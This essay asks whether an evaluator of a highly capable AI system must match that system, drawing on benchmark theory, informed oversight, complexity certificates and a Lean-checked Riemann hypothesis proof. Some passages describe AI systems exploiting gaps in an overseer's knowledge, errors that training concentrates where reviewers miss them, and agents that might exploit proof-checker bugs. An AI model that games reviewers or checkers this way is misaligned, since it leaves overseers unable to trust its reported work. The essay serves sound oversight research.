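# Must the evaluator of a highly capable AI system be at least as capable as the system?

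## What does it mean to evaluate a system more capable than its evaluator?

AI evaluation means testing an AI system to learn how well it performs, where it fails and how it is likely to behave once people rely on it. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) define it as measuring and anticipating the behaviour of AI systems, and their effects on society, to inform decisions about their use. Developers evaluate models before releasing them, companies evaluate them before handing work over to them, and the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks.

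Evaluators usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that they give to every system under the same conditions so that differences in score reflect differences between the systems. Burden and colleagues trace the method back to the 1980s. It relied on the assumption, which seldom needed stating, that the people who set the test could do the tasks themselves or at least recognise a correct result. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made that assumption doubtful in a growing number of fields. For example, if a system is better at mathematics than the person who marks its work, it is unclear what the mark shows.

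One answer is that the evaluator must be at least as capable as the system. This is already roughly a working rule when one language model scores another. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) note that the evaluator is "typically expected to be more capable than the one being assessed", though they are describing common practice, not recommending it. They do not specify in what respect the evaluator is expected to be more capable, or for what kind of evaluation, and whether the rule is sound depends on both.

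### Evaluators, answers and judges

The *evaluator* assesses a system, and can be a person, a program, a model, or a procedure that combines them. *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, by Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, describes it as a system that obtains information about another system by observing what it does. The *evaluated system* is the AI system being assessed. What counts as part of that system is partly a choice, since the same model may score very differently with a web browser and a large computing budget than without them. Carro and colleagues therefore list tools, settings and budget among the conditions that an evaluation should report.

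*Ground truth* is the correct answer to a question, or the true quality of a piece of work, whether or not anyone knows it. An *answer key* is the set of answers recorded as correct for a test. Machine-learning papers often use "ground truth" for both, which does little harm as long as the key is right. But keys contain errors, and a system loses points for answering correctly where the key is wrong.

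Many tasks have no single correct answer. Two good summaries of the same report may have almost no sentences in common. For such tasks, the evaluator may apply a rubric (a written list of what a good answer contains) or state a preference. Increasingly, the evaluator is a *judge model*, a language model that scores the outputs of other systems by choosing the better of two or grading each one. Judge models are cheap and fast, but El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the scores inherit the judge's biases and failures.

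An evaluation can therefore require skill at two points. Carro and colleagues distinguish the annotator, who labels the test questions before the system sees them, from the evaluator in a narrower sense, who judges the system's output. An evaluator who marks from a key needs little skill because the annotator has already worked out the answers, while one who judges an open-ended essay has no such help.

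### Four jobs with one name

The word "evaluation" covers several activities. Burden and colleagues observe that the AI Act uses it in one article to mean measuring what a model can do and in another to mean identifying the risks it poses. El Filali and Bedar complain that developers and users treat three aims as interchangeable: checking that a change has not broken a model, ranking models against each other, and establishing scientifically what a model is capable of. Bieger and colleagues add the aim of trust, which means being able to predict how the system will behave in situations its designers did not foresee. To determine how capable an evaluator must be, we need to separate four jobs: measuring a level of ability, ranking systems, finding faults, and certifying that a system is fit for a use.

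Suppose a university asks a clerk who knows little beyond arithmetic to mark an advanced mathematics exam using an answer key. Each answer ends in a number or a formula, which the clerk compares with the key.

The clerk can count the matches, with some slips. For example, the clerk may mark a candidate wrong for writing ln 2 where the key has ½ ln 4, although the two are equal. But measuring ability takes more than an accurate count. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, distinguishes performance, which is how well a system does on a particular test, from capability, the underlying ability that performance is supposed to reveal. A weak candidate may score 80 per cent on trivial questions, while an excellent one may score lower on very hard questions. To infer ability from a score, somebody has to know how difficult each question is and which abilities it draws on. Jo and Wilson (2025),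 in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, make the general point that a benchmark score is an inference that presupposes some theory of what being capable at the task means. The examiner who set the paper may have such a theory, but the clerk does not.

Ranking is less demanding. If one candidate matches the key on 80 per cent of the questions and another on 50, the first is probably the better mathematician, even if nobody can say how hard the test was. A few errors in the key would rarely reverse so wide a gap. Ranking is harder at the top of the scale. Burden notes that two systems that both score 99 per cent may still differ in capability, because the test does not distinguish between high performers. A single wrong entry in the key may also decide the order of candidates this close together. So the clerk can rank candidates as long as the test contains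 questions that the strongest still sometimes get wrong, and the key is accurate enough for the size of the gap between them.

If the exam asks for proofs, a candidate may prove a theorem differently from the answer key. The clerk cannot tell whether the proof is sound, and checking its final line doesn't help, since every candidate ends with the statement they were asked to prove. But if a rival candidate points to a line where the proof multiplies 7 by 8 and gets 54, the clerk can confirm the mistake without understanding the rest. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) base an evaluation method on this difference. They argue that a human checker may be unable to confirm that a 50-page proof is valid throughout, but can often check one alleged error. They call the evidence that demonstrates an error, such as a counterexample or a failing test case,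 a "witness". A confirmed witness shows that the answer is wrong, but an answer without one may still contain errors that the scrutiny it received did not find.

Finding a fault thus involves locating it and recognising it, and different parties can do these two tasks. Unlike measuring or ranking, it requires only one confirmed instance to produce a result, however well the system did elsewhere. An average over many questions matters little to someone who wants to know the worst a system might do. Burden and colleagues describe a branch of safety evaluation that looks for such extreme cases, commonly by "red-teaming", in which people or automated agents try to provoke harmful behaviour.

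Certification depends on conditions outside the exam. An engineering firm wants to know whether the best candidate can check the load calculations for its bridges without supervision. The candidate's marks are relevant evidence, but the firm needs to predict how the candidate will handle calculations that nobody has written yet, under deadlines and with incomplete drawings. Burden argues that calling a system fit for purpose always means making a prediction of this kind. As an illustration, he imagines that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could defeat a world champion and yet lose to an amateur. Whether such a machine is "good at chess" depends on whom it will play. The certifier has to know what the use involves, how closely the test resembles it, and how much failure is acceptable. A perfect answer key contains none of this information. An expert mathematician who has never seen a construction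 site would lack most of it too, so a certifier can fall short for reasons other than mathematical ability.

### What "capable" means, and three versions of the claim

A clerk with an answer key can mark an exam fairly well without being able to pass it. Whether this counts against the claim that an evaluator must be at least as capable as the system depends on what "capable" means, and on whether the evaluator is the clerk alone or the clerk with the key.

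In ordinary speech, a capable person or system has high overall ability across many kinds of task. Comparisons on this basis are less firm than they sound, because abilities do not line up on a single scale. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) formalizes this point. It represents each agent, human or machine, by the distinctions it can draw. If an agent cannot tell two inputs apart, it must reach the same conclusions about both. One agent is at least as sharp as another only if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the other can. Often neither of two agents meets this condition, because each confuses inputs that the other can tell apart, and Mahran expects this to be the normal case. Drawing a distinction is necessary for ability but not sufficient, since a student may see that two equations differ without being able to solve either. Still, under this model, an evaluator that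 cannot tell two answers apart must give them the same grade, even if they deserve different ones.

In a narrower sense, "more capable" means more skilled at the task being tested. Carro and colleagues report a philosophical account on which a system has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried, so neither one failure nor one lucky success shows whether it has the capability. The candidates are more capable than the clerk in this sense because they are better at advanced mathematics. This is skill at producing answers, which does not necessarily come with skill at judging answers produced by someone else.

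Finally, an evaluator may have advantages other than ability. An examiner with a week and a computer algebra program can settle questions that the same examiner could not answer in a three-hour sitting. Private information can help even more. A hospital that tests a diagnostic program on old cases knows how each patient's illness turned out, so its staff can score the program without being better diagnosticians than it is. The evaluated system may have such advantages too. Mahran notes that a study has to choose whether to define the agent as the bare model or as the model with its prompts and tools. A fair comparison states this choice openly for both the evaluator and the system.

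These meanings give three versions of the claim.

The *general version* is that an evaluator must be at least as capable overall as the system it evaluates. The clerk is a counterexample, at least when the job is to rank candidates who are far apart in ability. Anyone who wants to keep the general version must restrict it to more demanding jobs, such as certifying a system for open-ended use.

The *task version* requires the evaluator to be at least as good as the system at the task under test; the evaluator's other abilities do not matter. This version is more plausible because it allows a specialist to evaluate a system that is far more able in every other field. But the clerk cannot do the exam either, which counts against this version too, unless the evaluator includes the mathematician who wrote the answer key.

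The *procedure version* does include the mathematician. It requires the whole procedure, including its people, programs, records, tools, time and information, to be at least as capable as the system, but no participant has to be that capable alone. Mahran shows that a group of observers can jointly distinguish every pair of inputs that at least one of them can distinguish, so the group may distinguish more pairs than any single member. For example, if one marker knows only algebra and another only geometry, each can catch errors that the other would miss.

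This version is the hardest to refute, but it risks becoming true by definition. If a procedure "matches" a system whenever it evaluates the system successfully, the claim rules nothing out. The claim has content only if the procedure's strength can be described without reference to its success as an evaluator, for instance by whether it could have produced answers as good as the system's. The claim could then be false. The clerk and the rival candidate who pointed to the arithmetical slip correctly rejected a proof, but they may well have been unable to prove the theorem themselves, even working together with unlimited time.

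### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says new benchmarks for language models are created and solved "with clockwork regularity". *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) analyses 60 of them and reports that nearly half are saturated, meaning that their scores barely distinguish between models any more. Marro and colleagues describe how mathematics tests moved in five years from grade-school arithmetic to research questions that take experts days, and conclude that people can no longer reliably write such questions and verify the answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR also finds capabilities getting harder to measure. The usual remedy for saturation is to set harder questions, but this works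 only if someone can still establish the right answers.

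## Why might an evaluator need to match the system?

One intuitive argument is that an evaluator less capable than the system will eventually be unable to tell good answers from bad ones. No single text contains the full argument, so the version below is a reconstruction from parts by different authors.

1. To judge an output, the evaluator must know what a good output is.
2. The evaluator knows this only if it can produce a good output or recognise one.
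3. A more capable system produces outputs that lie beyond the evaluator's ability.
4. So the evaluator's scores for those outputs stop tracking their quality.

This argument also has narrower versions. An answer key limits how good a system can appear, and according to one claim, a perfect user simulator (a program that plays the part of a user) would be as hard to build as general AI.

### Where the argument is weakest

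Premise 1 is mostly unobjectionable if knowing what a good output is can mean having a way to tell whether an output is good. A timekeeper can tell whether a race was fast without being able to run that fast.

Premise 2 allows an evaluator to gain this knowledge by either production or recognition, so premise 3 has to rule out both. But when people call one system more capable than another, they usually mean that it produces better work. Being less capable in this sense rules out production but not recognition, because an evaluator who could never have written a proof may still recognise that it is sound. The argument therefore looks stronger than it is, since a reader can accept premise 2 while thinking of recognition and premise 3 while thinking of production, without noticing the change.

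Premise 3 is the weakest step in every version of the claim, but it is weaker in some versions than in others. The general version requires that an evaluator with less overall ability than the system will fail to recognise good work on whatever task is being tested. The example of the clerk with the answer key shows that this is false for some tasks. The task version requires only that people who cannot produce work of a given standard cannot recognise it either. The procedure version requires the premise only for systems that outdo what the evaluator can do with all of its people, programs, records and time. The premise is most plausible there, because such a system has outdone everything that might have helped the evaluator recognise good work.

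Premise 3 would be easier to defend if recognising good work required the ability to produce it, and Bieger and colleagues adopt a theory of understanding that suggests it might. In this theory, a system understands something to the extent that it can predict it, explain it, achieve goals with respect to it and recreate it, with recreation perhaps the strongest evidence. They intend this as a way to test AI systems, but if it also applied to evaluators, a judge who could not have produced the work would understand it incompletely. But incomplete understanding is often enough to reach a verdict. The clerk who confirmed that 7 times 8 is not 54 understood almost nothing of the proof. Bieger and colleagues also set no minimum ability when they define an evaluator as an observing system, and the evaluators they have in mind include users, teachers and rivals looking for a weakness.

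Bieger and colleagues describe one method that gets worse as the system gets better. An evaluator who knows a good solution can compare it with the system's behaviour and trace each deviation to a gap in knowledge or a leap in reasoning. Once the system is better than that solution, a deviation may also be an improvement, and the evaluator cannot tell which it is from the comparison alone.

An evaluator who misjudges some outputs may still give scores that broadly track quality, if the mistakes are random. The scores are less reliable if the mistakes all favour the system. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives a reason to expect this bias when AI agents do alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. It argues that optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

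For example, suppose that a system makes 100 kinds of mistake and its reviewers can detect 90 of them. If training removes all 90, ten remain and the reviewers find nothing wrong. Up to this point, the better score reflects a real improvement. But further training could make the remaining ten more frequent without lowering the score. The paper adds that agents are likely to make errors that do not resemble human ones, and that their work may rest on arguments that people cannot evaluate. This last point is premise 3 in its stronger sense, as a failure of recognition, though the paper presents it only as a possibility.

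### The informed oversight problem

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls a closely related difficulty the informed oversight problem. A developer trains a system to propose actions that an overseer will score highly. For this to work, the overseer must be able to find out everything the system knows about how good each action is. Otherwise the system can learn to exploit what the overseer doesn't know.

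One of his examples is a system whose task is to produce original art. If it copies an obscure painting, the finished picture may not reveal the copying. An overseer who has never seen the original may score the copy highly, even if the overseer is better than the system at painting and judging art. The overseer lacks information about how the system made the picture, and skill at the task would not supply it. An evaluator could therefore satisfy the task version of the claim and still fail.

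One remedy is to let the overseer inspect the system's internal reasoning as well as its output. The wiki entry *informed oversight* objects that the overseer would then have to understand something of how the system's mind works. It prefers a solution that would need only weak assumptions about the system's internal design.

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tries to define what a good enough overseer would be. He compares the overseer's beliefs with any beliefs that one could reasonably ascribe to the system, whether or not the system would report them. Let E₁ stand for the overseer's expectations, E₂ for the system's, and E for those of an outside observer. The overseer *dominates* the system, from the observer's point of view, if for every bounded quantity X

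E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)],

where Φ is any suitably simple fact about what the overseer and the system believe. In words, whatever the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs, the observer's best estimate of X is what the observer then expects the overseer's estimate to be. For example, suppose the overseer puts the chance that a painting is a copy at 20 per cent, while the system's internal workings imply 90 per cent. An observer for whom the overseer dominates will still say 20. This is reasonable only if the overseer has already taken into account whatever led the system to 90.

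Christiano notes that no fixed overseer can dominate every possible system, because programs can have arbitrarily sophisticated beliefs. He therefore lets the overseer become more powerful as the system does, and is mainly interested in overseers only slightly more powerful than the systems they oversee. Of these texts, this comes closest to the claim that an evaluator must match the system. It is a form of the procedure version, since his candidate overseers are procedures that combine people with AI systems, and some of them can use the system's own internal states as a hint. His standard is also more demanding than most evaluation, such as ranking two systems on arithmetic, because he wants an overseer that a system could not trick even if it tried.

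Christiano's examples also show how an overseer might learn what a system knows without being as good at discovery. Suppose a program searches through many possible rules and finds that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. An overseer with the same records can check how well the rule fits them and then draw the same conclusions as the program, without having to find the rule itself. A harder case is a program that simulates a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob inside. The program arguably has extensive beliefs about Alice and Bob, but in the form of facts about atoms, so the overseer would have to work out which arrangements of atoms correspond to which facts about people. Christiano suggests searching for hypotheses that link the two levels, which he thinks is possible in principle but not trivial. He also says that none of the practical schemes he lists would plausibly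 succeed without some further mechanism.

### Tests for any level of intelligence

Other researchers have tried to build a test that works however intelligent the subject is. A successful test would refute the general claim that an evaluator must be as capable as the system, at least for measurement. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) set out to design such a test for any biological or artificial system, present or future. Their slides on the work list "no human intervention" among the requirements.

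They began from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as average success across all computable environments. An environment is a program that sends an agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. Each environment is weighted in proportion to 2⁻ᴷ, where K, its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can run this as a test, because K is uncomputable and the definition calls for infinitely many environments. The weighting also favours trivial environments, since by the slides' calculation the 256 simplest account for 99.6 per cent of the score.

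Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replaced K with a computable measure that also accounts for running time, and they used a finite sample of environments. They required environments in which the agent's actions can always affect its rewards and an agent acting at random scores zero on average. The test starts with simple environments and moves to more complex ones as the agent succeeds.

In one of their examples, an agent moves around a grid of nine by nine cells together with two objects called Good and Evil, each of which repeats a fixed pattern of movements. At every step the agent's reward is

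r = 1/(d(Good) + 1) − 1/(d(Evil) + 1),

where d is the agent's distance from the object. If the agent shares a cell with Good while Evil is five cells away, it earns 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. To do well, the agent has to work out the patterns from what it observes. The scoring program only has to measure two distances, and it can do this equally well for a simple program or for an agent far more intelligent than any person. The rules for choosing the next environment are simple too, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call the test's adaptability "non-intelligent".

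This works because the designers decide what counts as success before the test begins. A good move in the grid is defined as one that earns reward, so the scoring program cannot miss a good move. Summaries and research plans have no such definition of success.

Even an accurately scored test may not measure what it is meant to measure. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) report an early trial in which people did not clearly outperform some standard learning programs on the same exercises, presented through different interfaces. They conclude that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly, and mention among the possible reasons that it was not adaptive, used only simple patterns and involved no social behaviour. The result looked wrong because everyone already believed that people were more intelligent than those programs. If a future test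 ranked one superhuman system above another, evaluators would have no such prior belief to help them notice a mistake.

In the same paper, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo grant that a more intelligent evaluator may test more effectively, especially since a superintelligent one might learn the best testing procedures as they are discovered. But an intelligent evaluator may follow no clear procedure and may not be fair or objective. They prefer a procedure that adapts to the subject but is still formal and standardised.

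Their own analysis suggests where intelligence would help most. A subject may fail because the test runs at the wrong speed or uses a form of communication that does not suit it. They therefore define the score as the maximum over all the configurations in which the evaluator could run the test:

U(π, M, Θ) = max over θ in Θ of lim (τ→∞) Υ(π, M, θ, τ).

No evaluator can try every configuration of a test, so the best score found so far tends to underestimate what the system can do. For example, Kate Allatt had locked-in syndrome, which leaves a person conscious but almost completely paralysed. Others assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. They didn't need to be cleverer than she was to discover this, but someone had to think of blinking as a way to communicate. An evaluator that is good at finding such ways for a system to respond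 will measure more of what the system can do, whether or not the evaluator could do the tasks itself.

### The law of requisite variety

A law from control theory can seem to supply the support that premise 3 lacks. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) and summarized it as "only variety can destroy variety". *Variety* is the number of distinguishable states that something can take. The law applies to a regulator that tries to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. If, for any fixed response by the regulator, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, then the number of different outcomes cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, even a perfect regulator leaves at least 4 outcomes, and keeping the outcome constant takes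 at least 12 responses.

Ashby's law of requisite variety is about counteracting disturbances. An evaluator does not have to counteract the outputs it marks, so the law does not imply that it needs as many states as the system has behaviours. Measurement deliberately reduces variety. A thermometer with a hundred marks can give the temperature of a bath whose molecules could be in an astronomical number of arrangements, because it ignores almost every difference between them. An examiner who marks essays as pass or fail needs only two verdicts, however many different essays the candidates could write. The examiner does need some signal that differs between the essays that should pass and those that should fail, but the law gives no reason to think that only an equally capable examiner could obtain it.

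Variety is also a poor measure of capability. A machine that prints random letters can produce more distinct pages than any mathematician without understanding mathematics. So even where the law applies, it sets a minimum number of responses for the regulator, not a minimum level of intelligence.

The law is more relevant when evaluation is part of controlling a system. If a safety team must repair each kind of fault in a different way, it needs at least as many repairs as there are kinds of fault. But one response may work for all of them, such as refusing to release the system. The outcome is then the same whatever the fault, so the law's condition that different disturbances lead to different outcomes no longer holds. Refusing every system would mean losing the benefits of the sound ones, so the team still has to recognise which ones are faulty. The argument therefore depends on premise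 3 again, and the law does not support that premise.

### Who evaluates the evaluator?

Suppose an evaluator is at least as capable as the system. Before anyone relies on it, someone has to check whether it judges well. If an evaluator must always be at least as capable as what it evaluates, this second evaluator must be at least as capable as the first, and it must be evaluated in turn. The chain has to start with people. So if the claim is true, nobody could ever have good grounds to trust an evaluator more capable than people, or a score it gave.

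Under Christiano's definition, whether an overseer dominates a system depends on the observer, who must already trust the overseer on every question. He points out that a procedure with Alice as the judge cannot qualify from his perspective unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows. He accepts that "eventually these evaluations do need to bottom out somewhere", and hopes that a better definition will remove the dependence on an observer.

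The history of thermometry suggests that worse instruments can also give us reason to trust better ones. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo criticize most intelligence tests for being built like early thermometers, without an exact definition of what they measure. But thermometers became very accurate anyway, and the philosopher Hasok Chang explains how in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

People first judged heat by touch. They then made thermoscopes, tubes without a numerical scale in which air or liquid moved as it warmed. They had reason to trust thermoscopes because the readings agreed with touch in clear cases, such as ice and boiling water. Once trusted, thermoscopes could be used to correct touch, the sense they had first been checked against. If you hold one hand in cold water and the other in hot, and then put both into a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels warm to the first hand and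 cool to the second, but a thermoscope shows a single level.

Adding numbers to a thermometer raised a problem of circularity. Dividing the tube into equal degrees assumes that the liquid expands evenly as the temperature rises, and checking this requires already knowing the temperature. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault got around the problem by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, which did not require knowing the true temperature. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred air. Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration, in which each stage uses an imperfect standard to build another that can correct it.

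This answers the regress logically, because it shows that a chain of instruments can improve without a perfect judge at the top. Whether evaluators of AI can build such a chain is less certain. Regnault's method exposes the faults that instruments do not share. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that AI outputs may be more correlated than the work of different people, because the systems share weights, data and training processes. If five judge models agree, they may all be making the same mistake. AI developers also often optimise systems against the scores that evaluators give them, a problem Regnault did not have with mercury.

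Even without such pressure, an instrument can fail outside the range in which anyone has checked it. Chang recounts that the naturalist Johann Georg Gmelin, travelling in Siberia in the 1730s, saw his mercury thermometer fall to −120 degrees Fahrenheit. The reading was false because mercury freezes at about −38 degrees Fahrenheit and contracts sharply as it does so, but investigators took decades to establish this. Evaluators run a similar risk when they confirm that a judge model agrees with experts on problems the experts can solve, and then use it on problems the experts cannot. An alcohol thermometer calibrated against mercury in milder cold could reveal the mercury thermometer's error, because alcohol stays liquid at much lower temperatures. An evaluator who wants to go beyond what experts can check likewise needs a second method that works on both sides of that limit and does not fail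 in the same way as the first.

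## When is checking an answer easier than finding it?

The argument holds only if a weaker evaluator cannot recognize an excellent output. For a large class of problems, it can, however capable the system is. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can be slow to solve but takes seconds to check. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, describes such cases precisely.

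### Certificates

Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 13,081. The obvious method is to divide by each prime number in turn. The first 26 primes, from 2 to 101, all leave a remainder, and the 27th, 103, goes in exactly 127 times. Anyone given the answer 103 × 127 can check it with one multiplication: 12,700 + 381 = 13,081.

Adding two digits to the number makes this search roughly ten times longer but the multiplication only slightly longer. RSA, a common form of encryption, uses 617-digit numbers. A laptop can multiply the factors of such a number in a fraction of a second, but nobody has publicly shown a practical way for ordinary computers to find them. That could change. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, though US agencies see no immediate and widespread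 threat. A fast factoring method would make finding the factors faster, and checking them would still be as easy as before.

A *certificate* is extra information that makes a claim quick to check. For the claim that 13,081 has a factor between 2 and 110, the number 103 is a certificate. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every true "yes" has a reasonably short certificate and no false "yes" has one. Formally, there must be a checking procedure V such that

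the answer for x is yes ⟺ V(x, w) accepts for some w with |w| ≤ p(|x|),

where x is the question (here, 13,081 and the limits 2 and 110), w is the certificate, |x| and |w| are their lengths, and p is a polynomial such as n² or n³. V's running time must also stay below some polynomial in the length of x, so that checking remains manageable as questions get longer.

Under this definition, V runs the same check whether the certificate w came from a lucky guess, a century of research or a machine far more intelligent than any person.

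The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean some answers are much harder to find than to check, but nobody had published a proof by late November 2026. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) put his confidence at 96 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic had just proved an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture. They had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard NP problem takes exponential time in the worst case, so the gap between finding and checking may be narrower than many experts assumed.

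An evaluator does not need to know whether P equals NP. If they differ, it can check some answers that it could not have found. If they are equal and someone discovers a practical algorithm, it can use that algorithm to find the answers too.

Mathematical proofs are also certificates. 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that an OpenAI model ruled out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that had troubled number theorists for decades. The model's proof was eight pages long, and Ben Green of Oxford later shortened it to five. An expert can check five pages in a few hours. The number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman took the existence of such proofs as a strong hint that P and NP differ. It is a weak hint at best, because that question concerns how the best possible algorithm performs on the hardest cases, not how much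 effort people spent on one theorem. But the proof does bear on the task version of the claim, because number theorists could check it even though their profession had failed to find it.

### Checking a program one output at a time

Many useful answers do not come with a certificate. In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan asked how a user could rely on a program's answer without having proved that the program is correct. They defined a *checker* as a second program that receives the question x and may run the first program, P, as often as it needs to. For any k that the user chooses, the checker must meet two conditions:

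- if P is correct on every input, the checker accepts its answer to x with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ;
- if P's answer to x is wrong, the checker rejects it with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

If program P is right on input x but wrong on other inputs, the checker may either accept P's answer or report a bug. Blum and Kannan also required the checker's running time, excluding the time it spends running P, to grow more slowly than P's. This stops anyone from checking P with a second solver, which might have the same bugs.

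Checking a matrix product can be easier than computing it. Let A be the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the table with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a faulty program returns a table C that has 51 in place of the 50. A method due to the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds picks a random column of zeros and ones, say r = (0, 1). Multiplying B by r gives (6, 8), and multiplying A by that result gives (22, 50). But multiplying C by r gives (22, 51), so the checker rejects C. If it had picked r = (1, 0), both calculations would have given (19, 43) and it would have missed the error. Each random trial misses a wrong product at most half the time, so the chance that 20 trials all miss it is less than one in a million.

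Multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and columns takes a trillion multiplications with the method taught in schools, while 20 trials of the checker take about six billion. Faster methods exist, but Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes OpenAI's proof that the work of multiplying two n-by-n tables grows as n to the power 9/4, even with the best possible method. The checker's work grows as n², so for large enough tables, computing the product takes provably more work than checking it.

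Such a checker also makes certification easier, because the certifier depends less on predicting how the system will behave. If the checker runs on every output, the certifier can rely on it to catch wrong answers, although catching a wrong answer does not give the user a right one.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The strongest case so far comes from mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, all lie on a single line, apart from a known series of "trivial" ones. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value. Mathematicians failed to prove it for more than 160 years.

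On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The main advances came in the six weeks before the announcement, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reprints much of it. Alpöge had guided the work towards a promising analogy with a simpler problem, and wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". He released the proof without a paper, as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematical arguments so that a computer can check every step. By comparison, Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that Lean users have built since 2017, has 2.5 million lines (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

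Nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day, but Lean made that unnecessary. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean is built around a small trusted program called the kernel, which must accept a proof before it counts. The kernel treats a proved implication as a function. For example, "if 4 divides n, then 2 divides n" takes a proof that 4 divides some number and returns a proof that 2 divides it. When a proof applies this function to 12, the kernel checks that the input is a proof that 4 divides 12, and then accepts the output as a proof that 2 divides 12. If the input is instead a proof that 3 divides 12, the kernel rejects the step. It checks the whole proof this way, expanding definitions where necessary, and finally confirms that the result matches the theorem as stated. Checking a proof doesn't require working out why a step is useful or what to try next, which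 is most of the difficulty of mathematics.

The kernel itself might contain a mistake. Breitner recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen an agent do this without being asked to. One precaution is to run several checkers by different authors, in the hope that they do not share a bug. Another is to use con-leche, a checker Breitner had just written, which comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

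*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on the day of the release by the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, records that by 22:05 UTC all 175,187 files had compiled without errors and several checkers had accepted them. One checker, Con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same result.

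Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so the company's AI helped to evaluate its own proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, also used Claude Code for his checks (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). But the verdicts came from the checkers, and both men published what others need to rerun the checks.

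On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, making it more than 200 times shorter. The next day, Rubinstein's team reported that six checkers had accepted it. People still understood little of the argument. Rubinstein's guide to it, written with help from three AI systems, was a 265-page draft that relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

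The general and task versions of the claim fail here, since a kernel that cannot find proofs checked this one correctly. The procedure version fails too, if a procedure's strength means its ability to produce answers as good as the system's. The procedure here included Mathlib, powerful computers and a community of experts, but nobody supposes it could have found the proof by itself. It succeeded because Alpöge and Claude had done the extra work of writing the proof in a form that a simple program could check. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written in ordinary mathematical prose. It was about 900 pages long and unfinished, and mathematicians were still working through it after the Lean proof had been certified.

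### What people still had to judge

A checker establishes that a proof proves a formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether the statement matches what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean, gives an example of a mismatch. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers a, b and c. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

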